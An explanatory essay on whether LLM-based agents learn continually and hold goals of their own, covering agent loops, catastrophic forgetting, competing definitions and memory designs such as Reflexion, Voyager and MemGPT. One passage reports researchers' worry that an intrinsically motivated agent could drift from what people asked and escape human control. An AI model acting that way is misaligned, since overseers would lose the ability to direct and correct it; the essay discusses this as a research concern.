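# Whether LLM-based agents can learn continually and pursue intrinsically motivated goals

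## How LLM-based agents are built, and the case against them

An LLM-based agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The LLM is a neural network that can only continue text, so the surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file. Programmers give these agents whole software tasks, and scientists use them in research.

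People disagree about whether LLM-based agents can learn continually, which roughly means getting lastingly better through experience in use without losing what they could do before. They also disagree about motivation, specifically whether an agent can pursue anything for its own sake or only ever serves goals that other people set. Sceptics tend to answer no to both questions at once, pointing to the way engineers build the agents.

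### The model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a whole text x, made of T tokens, as a product of these single steps:

p_θ(x) = p_θ(x₁) · p_θ(x₂ | x₁) · … · p_θ(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

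θ denotes the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Training on a vast body of text adjusts θ so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If the sequence begins with a prompt z, the output comes from p_θ(x | z), so it depends on both the weights and the prompt. Much of the disagreement below is about how much to attribute to the prompt.

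A shorter phase of training by reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the general objective of this sort of learning:

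J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ]

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the learner picks action a_t in situation s_t; r is the reward; γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less; and E is the average over possible outcomes. Learning means changing π to raise J. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and someone else chose r.

In most deployed systems, the weights stop changing when training ends, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a survey of what AI might take from neuroscience. The survey also notes that researchers are working to change this. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most LLM agents run on frozen models because continually updating the weights costs too much and is too complicated. These models therefore use the same weights in every conversation.

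### One failing test

A fixed network can do a job that takes many steps when it is combined with ordinary code called a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, runs whatever tools the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the loop behind the company's coding tool, Claude Code, a programmer starts an agent in a codebase it has never worked on and types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file that handles logins. Before the model receives that sentence, the harness has already given it a good deal of other text. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session on a similar login bug, with illustrative sizes: 4,200 tokens of standing instructions,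 680 of notes from earlier sessions, 1,800 of project conventions, and some smaller items. These total about 7,850 tokens, to which the user's request adds 45.

The loop begins when the model outputs a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it and appends the result, which shows three failures. Next, the model outputs a request to read auth.ts and the test file, and the harness appends their contents. The model then outputs an edit to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again. The three failing tests now pass. Finally, the model outputs a message with no tool request, and the harness treats that as the end of the job.

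*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. The context c_k is all the text given to the model at step k. The model samples an action a_k from p_θ(· | c_k), the harness carries it out and gets an observation o_k, and the next context is c_k followed by a_k and o_k. The model's parameters θ stay the same throughout. Codex also keeps its requests stateless, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, and the model can use earlier steps only because their text is in the context.

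The four components that people usually cite when they call an agent more than a language model all enter at this point.

The agent uses retrieval to work with code that was not in its training data. In Anthropic's simulation, the model outputs a search for "refreshToken", which adds 600 tokens of matching lines to the context. Reading the main login file adds another 2,400. Searching the web or a company's documents works the same way. The model writes a query, and the next prompt includes the results.

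An agent's plans are also text. Codex gives the model a tool called update_plan, which accepts a written plan and an explanation. Once written, the plan is part of the context, and every later step is conditional on it. The same is true of the "reasoning" that a model produces before it acts. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that this apparent deliberation is a prediction of what is likely to follow the prompt and some "thinking" keywords.

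In this task, the feedback is the list of three failures and, later, the report that the tests pass. Feedback can also be a correction the programmer types halfway through, or the rejection message the harness inserts when the user's settings block an action.

The agent needs a separate memory only to carry information between sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the earlier conversation. The agent can write notes to a file, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file when the next session opens. If the agent had learned from failed runs that these tests need a running local database, a note saying so would save it from having to rediscover this in the next session. But the note would only be added to the prompt, and Anthropic's guide to the memory feature warns that the model treats such notes as context, not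 as enforced settings, so the agent can read the note and still make the same mistake.

Contexts also fill up. The harness then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and instructions from early in the session can get lost. In Anthropic's simulation, the summary is 12 per cent as long as what it replaces. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item that users can't read, so "text" is a slight simplification, but the item is still input and doesn't change the model's weights.

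The agent's repair to auth.ts is the one change that lasts without any notes, so tomorrow's session will start from a better codebase. A sceptic will reasonably say that the agent itself has not improved.

### The argument in four steps

The case against these agents is spread over several authors, who do not all hold every part of it. Assembled, it goes like this:

1. Learning driven by curiosity, emotion and long-term goals differs in kind from optimising an external reward.
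2. External objectives shaped the model, and its weights have been fixed ever since.
3. Retrieval, planning, memory and feedback alter only the input to that fixed model.
4. Therefore the agent neither learns continually nor has goals of its own.

The first two steps draw on a contrast Dupoux and colleagues make between how children and AI models learn. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child, follow a parent's instruction or stop and daydream about it, and switches between these ways of learning unaided. AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". Instead, a team of engineers does the learning for them by collecting the data, designing the rewards and training the components in sequence. Dupoux and colleagues think this creates a practical problem, because the world keeps producing cases that were not in the training data, and when a fixed model encounters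 too many of them, people have to build a new one.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues against LLM-based agents on both learning and goals. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interviewer suggested that today's assistants do learn, since they store memories about their users and adapt within a conversation. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." In an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that predicting the next token is "not a substantive goal", because a system that only predicts tokens has no influence on which ones arrive. Patel answered that reinforcement learning has since given models the goal of solving hard mathematics problems. Sutton agreed that in mathematics they can have the goal of finding a proof, but said "they are in some way given that goal".

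Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) make an engineering version of the complaint in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*. They observe that most conversational agents have no explicit mechanism for motivation, and that any motivation they have is implicit in the prompt or the fine-tuning. They propose adding a set of needs, such as competence and the reduction of uncertainty, which the agent would track and keep within bounds. Sutton, by contrast, regards the language model as the wrong place to start.

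The argument's description of how agents work is largely right. Most products do run on fixed weights, though one reason is cost, which could stop being an obstacle. The walkthrough of the failing test also supports the claim that the four components work by changing the model's input.

The word "only" is the problem, because a model's output depends on its prompt as much as on its weights. In the example, the three failures did change what the agent did next. Sutton told Patel that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next" and make no changes as a result. Taken literally, that is false of an agent in the middle of a session. It is still true that the weights don't change, so nothing the agent learns outlasts the session unless the harness stores it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent whose harness does this, with a frozen model and an external memory of written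 rules drawn from its past attempts at banking tasks. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it learned from pass-or-fail verdicts, and to 2.6 times when it learned from corrections.

To conclude from premise 3 that the agent does not learn, a sceptic must also assume that improvement stored outside the weights is not learning. Some researchers reject that assumption. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback to adapt how they act, and they see a growing role for learning at the time of use. They and Sutton are looking at the same systems but disagree about what to call this process, and perhaps also about how far the method can go, which experiments can settle.

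The claim of a difference in kind (premise 1) needs more defence than it usually gets. The formula for J does not require r to come from outside the learner. Dupoux and colleagues themselves list curiosity and novelty as rewards that a learner can generate internally, and the learner then maximises them as it would any other reward. If curious learning is different in kind, the difference would have to lie in where the reward comes from, or in something the formula leaves out, rather than in the optimisation.

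### Three gaps

The fullest recent statement of the sceptical view comes from a paper on creativity by Franceschelli and Musolesi, who distinguish two senses of the word. In the functionalist sense, creativity depends on whether the product is new, surprising and valuable. They accept that LLM agents can achieve much of this. They cite GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified itself. They say agents cannot yet transform a whole field of ideas, but that is a judgement about the systems of early 2026, and the sceptical argument does not depend on it.

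In the ontological sense, creativity depends on how the product came about and who made it. Even in this sense, they accept that the agent loop has fixed two weaknesses of the bare model. An agent can evaluate its work before handing it over and respond to its surroundings, including other agents, but three gaps remain.

The first is intrinsic motivation. Agents "work only on external inputs", whereas creative people usually find the task interesting in itself and do better on problems they discovered than on problems they were given. Engineers have long added curiosity bonuses to reinforcement learning, but Franceschelli and Musolesi call this an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation, since it only gives the agent an incentive to prefer solutions with certain properties. They see real intrinsic motivation as interest in the task at hand, or even the choice to reframe the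 task to enjoy it more.

The next objection is that LLM-based agents don't learn continually from experience, because what happens in an episode doesn't change the model. Retrieval can bring in facts from after the training date, and some agents can write new tools and keep them, but all of it goes as a prompt to "the same, old LLM", which processes it with the same probabilities. On this view, past experience doesn't shape future experience. This restates premise 3 and has the same weakness, because a stored tool or rule is past experience and does shape what the agent does later.

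Finally, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents lack intentionality and personality. An agent follows a programmed routine, and although it can select its next action, it "cannot refuse to generate a response". Its answer is simply the last output of a probabilistic model, with no personal history behind it. However, Anthropic lists "refusal" among the reasons a model may stop, for cases in which it declined the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi could reply that a refusal is also generated output, which is true, but then their complaint is that the model must produce some output when the program calls it. It is hard to see why that should count against having intentions, since people can't stop their brains from responding to a question either.

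The two authors are wary of closing these gaps. An agent with authentic intrinsic motivation might enjoy useless tasks, or drift too far from what people asked of it, and so escape human control. They also worry that an agent that chose its own ways of learning, set its own goals and wrote its own reward functions might no longer be a useful tool for creative work. These are reasons not to build such an agent. They don't support the claim that nobody can build one, and if anything they rest on the assumption that somebody could.

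### Two conclusions, not one

The conclusion of the four-step argument joins two claims with "neither … nor", and each could be false while the other is true.

An agent could learn without wanting anything. A spam filter that retrains every night on the messages users mark as junk keeps improving, but nobody thinks it wants a clean inbox. The banking agent in *Learning on the Job* is a more relevant example. It gets better at its work, but external verdicts determine what counts as better.

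It is also possible to want things without learning. People with severe amnesia form almost no new lasting memories of events, but they still want food and company. Similarly, if engineers trained an agent on a reward for reaching unfamiliar places and then froze its weights, it might keep seeking out unfamiliar places indefinitely while retaining nothing of what it found. Whether that would be a goal of its own is debatable, but frozen weights don't settle the question and, if anything, make a goal more stable.

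Some sceptics would resist separating learning from goals. Sutton holds that learning requires a goal, because without one no outcome counts as better or worse. That seems right, but the goal need not be the learner's own. The spam filter can learn from its users' idea of junk. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that, conversely, having goals may depend on learning. They cite one argument that continual learning is necessary for consciousness, and another that only a state which could in principle be conscious can be intentional. Together these would imply that an agent that cannot learn continually cannot intend anything. Both arguments are contested. Amnesia casts doubt on the first, because amnesic patients are conscious despite their impaired memory, but it doesn't clearly refute it, because they can often still learn new skills.

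The same authors also include motivation in their description of human-like continual learning. They write that people take in new information differently depending on its emotional impact and on their own interests and goals. By that definition, an agent without goals of its own does not learn continually, however much it improves. But they also recognise a narrower kind of continual learning, in which an agent comes to work better with its users and each new piece of work builds on earlier ones. An agent could do this without caring about the users or the work.

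## What counts as continual learning

Computer scientists were studying continual learning decades before LLM-based agents existed. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al.) defines it as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Neural networks are good at acquiring knowledge but bad at retaining it while they acquire more, and most of the classical research addresses this problem.

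### Forgetting, and ceasing to learn

Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. This procedure doesn't preserve what the weights did for earlier tasks, so training on something new can erase an old ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still occurs in large language models.

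Learning a new task can make a model forget an old one, even if the model has only two weights. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss is the square of its error, and both weights start at 0. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, so the untrained model has a loss of 4. Training on A raises both weights equally until they reach 1, where the loss is 0. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is −1. Only w₁ affects this prediction, so training on B moves w₁ from 1 to −1 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now has a loss of 0 on B, but on A it predicts −1 + 1 = 0, so its loss on A is 4 again.

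The model could solve both tasks at once with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3. But nothing in task B alone leads the algorithm to change w₂.

A developer could resist the forgetting by penalising any movement away from the weights that solved A. With a penalty of strength λ, training on B minimises

(w₁ + 1)² + λ[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

which leaves w₂ at 1 and puts w₁ at (λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

| λ | w₁ after training on B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
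|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| very large | 1 | 0 | 4 |

This is the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (being able to gain new ones). The developer can avoid it by mixing examples of A back in while training on B, so that gradient descent finds weights that solve both. AI companies do something similar when they update a model, blending old data with new, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

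Loss of plasticity is a separate failure, in which a network that has trained on many tasks in a row becomes bad at learning new ones. One cause is dead units. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If earlier training has made a unit's input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Slightly changing its weights makes no difference to the output, so gradient descent never updates them. These dead units can accumulate over a long series of tasks.

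Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed address this with continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with fresh ones. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton went further and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. Fresh units give a network room to learn, but it is less clear how they would protect what it already knows, since the two-weight model forgets task A even though it has no dead units.

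People forget too, so a definition that allowed no forgetting would exclude humans. But human forgetting is mostly gradual, which Transformer attributes to a division of work in the brain. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

Freezing a language model's weights after release corresponds to the bottom row of the table. It preserves the model's existing abilities, but anything new has to be stored outside the weights, usually as text. Whether an agent that does this is learning continually depends on the definition.

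### A broad definition and a narrow one

On the broad definition, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes lasting changes while in use. The change can be to its weights, its context, its stored memories, its harness or its tools. This part is more or less yes or no. How effective a learner the agent is comes in degrees, and depends on

- how constantly it updates, with small changes after most experiences ranking above rare large ones;
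- how efficiently the updates give it useful knowledge and new abilities;
- how well it keeps the abilities it already had.

"Lasting" is also a loose term. A lesson about a three-month project only has to last three months, so even a very long context could qualify. Efficiency includes human effort. An agent that fails a few times, finds what works and writes it down is a better continual learner than one that needs an engineer to read the logs and write the note.

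By this standard, any coding agent that keeps a notes file already learns continually, though weakly. People who favour the broad definition tend to accept that. Many of them also suspect that some learning will have to change the model's weights, because language models perform poorly when the context contains many unfamiliar ideas that depend on each other.

The NeurIPS *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) takes a stricter view, attributing the apparent adaptation of today's agents to prompting, retrieval, memory and tools "rather than genuine internal learning". Its formal definition is more permissive. It requires systems to keep acquiring, consolidating and refining knowledge and capabilities during deployment, without catastrophic forgetting or repeated large-scale retraining. The definition doesn't mention weights, so an agent with good enough notes could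 satisfy it.

The narrow definition counts only learning that builds new understanding. Its main examples are the human brain and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and became a superhuman player of chess and Go. Such learners acquire new ways of thinking about their world, rather than just keeping track of information. They can go from knowing nothing to expertise, building each stage on the last, and can discover things that nobody has shown them. On this view, a filing system can't replace this kind of learning for a language model, just as it couldn't let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert.

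This is a demanding standard. Much of what a new employee learns in the first six months, such as who approves what and which database is unreliable, would not meet it.

### Can notes build new understanding?

The narrow definition would matter less if notes could produce new understanding, but its defenders have an argument that they can't. It concerns the way a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, reads its context. To choose each token, the model runs the context through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. This is one forward pass, and within it information never moves back down. The argument then goes:

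1. The concepts of a new field build on one another. Nobody understands eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them.
2. A newcomer therefore has to work the concepts out in sequence.
3. A forward pass has room for only as many sequential steps as the model has layers.
4. Whatever the model writes for itself is just more context, which the next pass reads from the bottom layer up with the same weights.
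5. So for a deep enough field, no textbook and no set of notes will give a frozen model the understanding it lacks. That has to go into the weights.

To illustrate this claim, suppose a language model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that grew out of it, and is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. The prediction, which nobody has tested, is that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A human student could after some months, because reading changes the student's brain, and a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the eighth.

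Critics mostly attack step 4. When a model writes a token, a result from the top layer feeds back into the bottom layer, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of up to about T × L steps. This is a large part of why models that reason at length before answering do better. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write itself an explanation, which its lower layers could process quickly and build on.

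Defenders answer that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes only add more of the same. They argue that if no explanation could make eigenvectors clear within one pass, writing more of them won't help. Critics respond that reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, and to notice when it has failed to understand something. Both sides in this exchange thought that existing models did this poorly. Text is a narrow channel, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

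A different reply seems more damaging to the conclusion. Suppose engineers let the bottom layer read the top layer's full state from the previous token. The weights would still be frozen, but the limit on sequential steps would be gone. The weights could then encode a rule for learning, while the changing internal state held what the model had learned. Evolution arguably did something similar with the brain, whose rules for changing its connections stay much the same through life. If that is right, the obstacle is how present transformers pass information from one token to the next, not the frozen weights themselves.

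The experimental evidence doesn't settle much. Researchers have trained transformers on recordings of another program improving at a task, to see whether the transformers would keep improving with their weights frozen. But a transformer that has seen the whole recording may simply have learned the program's best strategy. A cleaner test would stop the recording before the program reaches its best and check whether the transformer overtakes it. Sceptics say that no study has shown this. In one toy experiment, a small network trained on 50 steps of a gambling problem kept learning until step 100, but it was a recurrent network, which carries its internal state forward and so isn't subject to the limit in question.

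Mathematics gives some indirect evidence. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's judgement that there is very little evidence of AI systems asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, without that ability. Long proofs show that a model can build up results in text, each resting on earlier ones, while its weights stay fixed. But most of the concepts in those proofs were probably familiar from training, so they don't test the case of the missing linear algebra. The argument against notes may hold for whole new sciences, but it is much weaker for ordinary jobs, where the model already has most of the concepts.

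### Four hard cases

Transformer compares language models to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that models have a kind of amnesia, because they have a huge memory in their weights and another in their context but no path from one to the other. Leonard's use of tattoos counts as continual learning on the broad definition but not on the narrow one.

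The man's case is difficult partly because we could judge either him alone or him together with his notes. The choice is easier for an LLM-based agent, because the harness that loads the notes is part of the agent. The agent can therefore learn even if the model inside it does not.

Patel thinks there is a low limit to what an agent can learn from such notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves written advice for the next. He argues that however long the line is, nobody in it will play well at the first attempt. That is surely true of the saxophone, but the example favours his conclusion because playing an instrument is a skill that people can hardly put into words. The banking agent in *Learning on the Job* improved a good deal from written rules, and much office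 work lies somewhere between its task and playing the saxophone.

**A model with an unlimited context.** Employers often say that new staff need six months to become useful. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) discusses the suggestion that a model's context could hold all six months. A model whose context never emptied would clearly meet the broad definition but not the narrow one, because defenders of the narrow definition think the problem is the depth of each forward pass, and a longer context adds no layers.

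Patel's own objection is about storage. Models keep intermediate results for every token they have read, and in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, these take up 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a million tokens, which Patel equates with roughly an hour of video, would need about 320 gigabytes. Training compresses its data far more: dividing the size of the model's weights by its 15 trillion training tokens gives 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. Patel adds that compression is useful in itself, because it forces a learner to keep general lessons instead of a transcript. Engineers are already finding ways to shrink the stored results, so the storage figure may soon be out of date, but the point about general lessons would hold even if storage were unlimited.

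A firm might retrain its model every month on user logs. No version of the model learns anything while people use it, but the service keeps improving from experience. Someone who studied the product for two years without knowing about model versions would conclude that it learns. NeurIPS's definition excludes this case if each update is a large retraining run.

The monthly interval can't be what matters, because updates can be made more often. Cursor, a coding tool, has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from whether people accept its suggestions, across more than 400 million requests a day. Patel points out that this model learns the same thing for everybody. Employees learn different things for different people, but as of June 2026 he knew of no system that did so by updating its weights. Another question is who directs the learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook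 on continual learning, told Transformer that a human-level learner would have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem to solve. In the monthly case, the firm's engineers do both.

An agent that is told a user's favourite colour and looks it up correctly a year later has stored a fact but gained no skill. It passes the broad test because the update lasted, but it scores poorly on new abilities. Defenders of the narrow definition say that it has gained information but no knowledge. They compare it to a Stone Age hunter with a database of a thousand textbooks, who still couldn't design a laser scanner because every entry would be unintelligible. The comparison doesn't fully fit language models, because most of what people have written about lasers is intelligible to them.

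Stored facts can also make an agent worse. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes giving two models an irrelevant note about apples. Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning it. Awkwardly, the broad definition counts an agent that picks up a lasting bad habit as a continual learner, because the habit is a persistent update.

A definition between the two avoids this by counting only lasting improvement that leaves earlier abilities intact. Under this definition, the favourite-colour agent learns continually only if what it stores makes it better at its tasks. The improvement can be stored anywhere, so how much an agent can improve by keeping notes is an open question that experiments can measure.

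### How much does it matter?

Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, did much to start the public argument. In June 2025, as Transformer reports, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast several months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August that his company had some evidence that the problem would prove easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

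Amodei and Patel disagree mainly about timing, since an ability can be missing, important and fairly easy to add. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagree with Patel about how important continual learning is. Lambert expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform the world without continual learning. Mowshowitz's reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

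Amodei later told Patel that models tend to get worse as their context grows, possibly because firms train them on short contexts and then serve them with long ones. That sounds like a fault engineers can fix by training on longer contexts. But in his June 2026 essay, Patel took the remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it.

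At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". Patel draws the same conclusion in his August predictions and suggests that governments inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of only once before release.

Some researchers still think continual learning could hold back the whole field. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked his guests what technical reason could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that continual learning might remain unsolved and models might fail to generalise beyond their training, though he thought this unlikely.

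Patel apparently still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, but he has changed his mind about how much this will slow progress. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) took the labs' practice of training in skills one at a time as a sign that no human-like learner was close. By mid-November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier that year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated his view of models' learning abilities and said that the lack limits their usefulness. He said that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now thinks these gaps will not slow progress for long, because AI research offers plenty of measurable targets, and models that are good at hitting such targets can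 do the research that gives later models the missing abilities. One target he proposes is how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

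## Learning through notes, retrieval and feedback

If a model's weights never change, an agent can learn to act differently only if the model reads something different. If the agent has a store of notes M, the harness can retrieve some of them, R(M, z), and add them to the task's prompt z, so that the model samples its action a from p_θ(a | z, R(M, z)) instead of p_θ(a | z). The agent learns this way only if M contains the right notes and the harness retrieves them when the agent needs them.

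### A lesson about cents

Suppose an online shop has an agent write its sales reports. In March, the agent adds up the price column in the "orders" database table and reports sales of $4,210,000 for the week. The finance manager replies that the shop takes in about $40,000 a week.

With the complaint in its context, the model produces two hypotheses: the query counted the same orders many times, or the prices are in cents. The agent checks both. No order appears twice, but the table lists order 1187 at 1999, and its receipt is for $19.99. The agent divides by 100, and the corrected report gives $42,100.

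To keep the lesson for later sessions, the model outputs a request to add a line to a notes file: "In the orders table, price is in cents. Divide by 100. Checked against the receipt for order 1187 in March." In a new session in April, the agent has to calculate the average order value. The harness loads the note, and the agent gets the answer right on the first try.

The note's wording matters because, if the shop's refunds table holds dollars, a note that said only "prices are in cents" would cause a new error in every report on refunds. The date matters because the shop's engineers might convert the orders table to dollars in June, and the agent would then need some way to tell that the rule was out of date. It also matters that the original query ran without an error message, so only the manager's email revealed the mistake.

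### Finding the note again

While the notes file is short, the harness can load all of it at the start of every session. Once there are thousands of notes, it has to select which ones to load.

One way to find a note is to search for words in it. A search for "price" finds the cents note, but a search for "revenue" doesn't. Even a different form of the same word can cause a miss. Mem0, which makes memory software for agents, had a keyword search that failed to match the question "what meetings did I attend?" with a note about "attending a meeting" (*Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm*, 2026).

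The other way is to search by similarity. A model turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a direction in space. Texts about similar things get similar directions. The harness also embeds the current task and picks the notes whose directions are closest to the task's. This can connect "revenue" with "price", but it may also return all the other notes about prices.

*Generative Agents* (2023) added two more considerations. The agents in this study are characters in a simulated village, and each has a memory stream, a growing list of sentences about what it has seen and done. Before a character acts, the program scores every memory:

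score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the similarity just described. The language model rates importance from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when the program first stores the memory. Recency falls by 0.5 per cent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1, adds them up, and puts as many of the highest-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

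The cents rule would do badly under this formula. A month has 720 hours, and 0.995⁷²⁰ is about 0.03. A remark about a database column would probably also get a low rating for importance. Suppose the April prompt has room for only one memory, and the other candidate is a complaint the manager made yesterday about a late report. With guesses for importance and relevance, the scores might be:

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
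|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in orders are in cents | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| The manager complained about a late report | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.99 |

The complaint scores higher than the cents rule, although only the cents rule matters for the task. A developer could fix this case by tripling the weight on relevance, which would give the cents rule 2.83 and the complaint 2.59. But the released program weights all three equally, and according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), that works well enough that most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

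### Working out what went wrong

In the cents story, the agent found the cause of its error before writing anything down. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) made this a separate step. An Actor attempts a task, an Evaluator scores it, and a Self-Reflection model uses the attempt and the score to write advice for the next attempt. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have found the lamp before looking for the mug. On the second attempt, it went straight to that desk and succeeded.

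A failure triggers the update, so the method depends on the Evaluator detecting failures. For household tasks, Shinn and colleagues used a simple rule that stopped the agent if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests. On one set of Python problems, about 16 per cent of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, so the agent submitted them with their errors. Without the tests, an agent that still reflected and revised did worse than one that didn't reflect, because it kept making harmful edits.

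The shop's first report would probably have passed an automatic evaluator, because it was tidy and its total looked plausible. Even after the manager's email, the agent could mistake the cause and write a reflection about removing duplicate orders. Even a correct reflection doesn't last long, because Reflexion usually keeps only the latest one to three reflections. Shinn and colleagues designed it for repeated attempts at the same task, and a lesson from March would be gone well before a different task in April.

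### Saving the procedure itself

An agent can also store a lesson as a program. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing code. GPT-4 proposes each task based on the character's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures, though the researchers supply the overall instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it and returns any errors and messages from the game. GPT-4 revises the program for up to four rounds before the agent moves on to another task.

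A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the program has achieved the task. If so, the harness adds the program to a skill library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For each later task, the harness retrieves the five most relevant programs. New programs can call old ones, so a longer program can make a stone shovel with a single call to an earlier one.

The second copy of GPT-4 sometimes judged programs wrongly. For example, it didn't always treat spider string in the character's inventory as proof that the character had beaten a spider, so a working program could be left out of the library. GPT-4 also proposed some impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

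A skill for the shop might be a function that loads the orders table and divides every price by 100. This is safer than a note in one respect, because the model no longer has to apply the rule each time. But if the function's description doesn't mention prices, the harness may not retrieve it, and if the agent queries the table directly, the function won't run. After the engineers switch to dollars in June, the function will make every total a hundred times too small, and the cause will be harder to spot in code than in a note.

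The shop could also build the function into the harness, so that every agent it runs would use it. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) treats the harness as a layer of learning separate from the model and the context.

### Deciding what to keep

Voyager's harness saves a skill whenever a program passes the check. In *MemGPT*, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) instead let the language model decide what to save. They borrowed the design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk.

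In MemGPT, the prompt contains fixed instructions, a small block of text that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Two databases sit outside the prompt, one with every past message and one for anything else the model chooses to save. When the prompt is about 70 per cent full, the harness inserts a warning so that the model can save important information. When the prompt is full, the harness removes a large part of the queue, perhaps enough to fill half the context window, and replaces it with a summary that also incorporates the previous summary.

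If the model writes the cents rule into the editable block, every later prompt will include the rule without retrieval. But the block has a fixed size, so the model may later delete the rule to make room. If the model never saves the rule, the March conversation is still in the message database, but the April agent would have to search for it and has no particular reason to.

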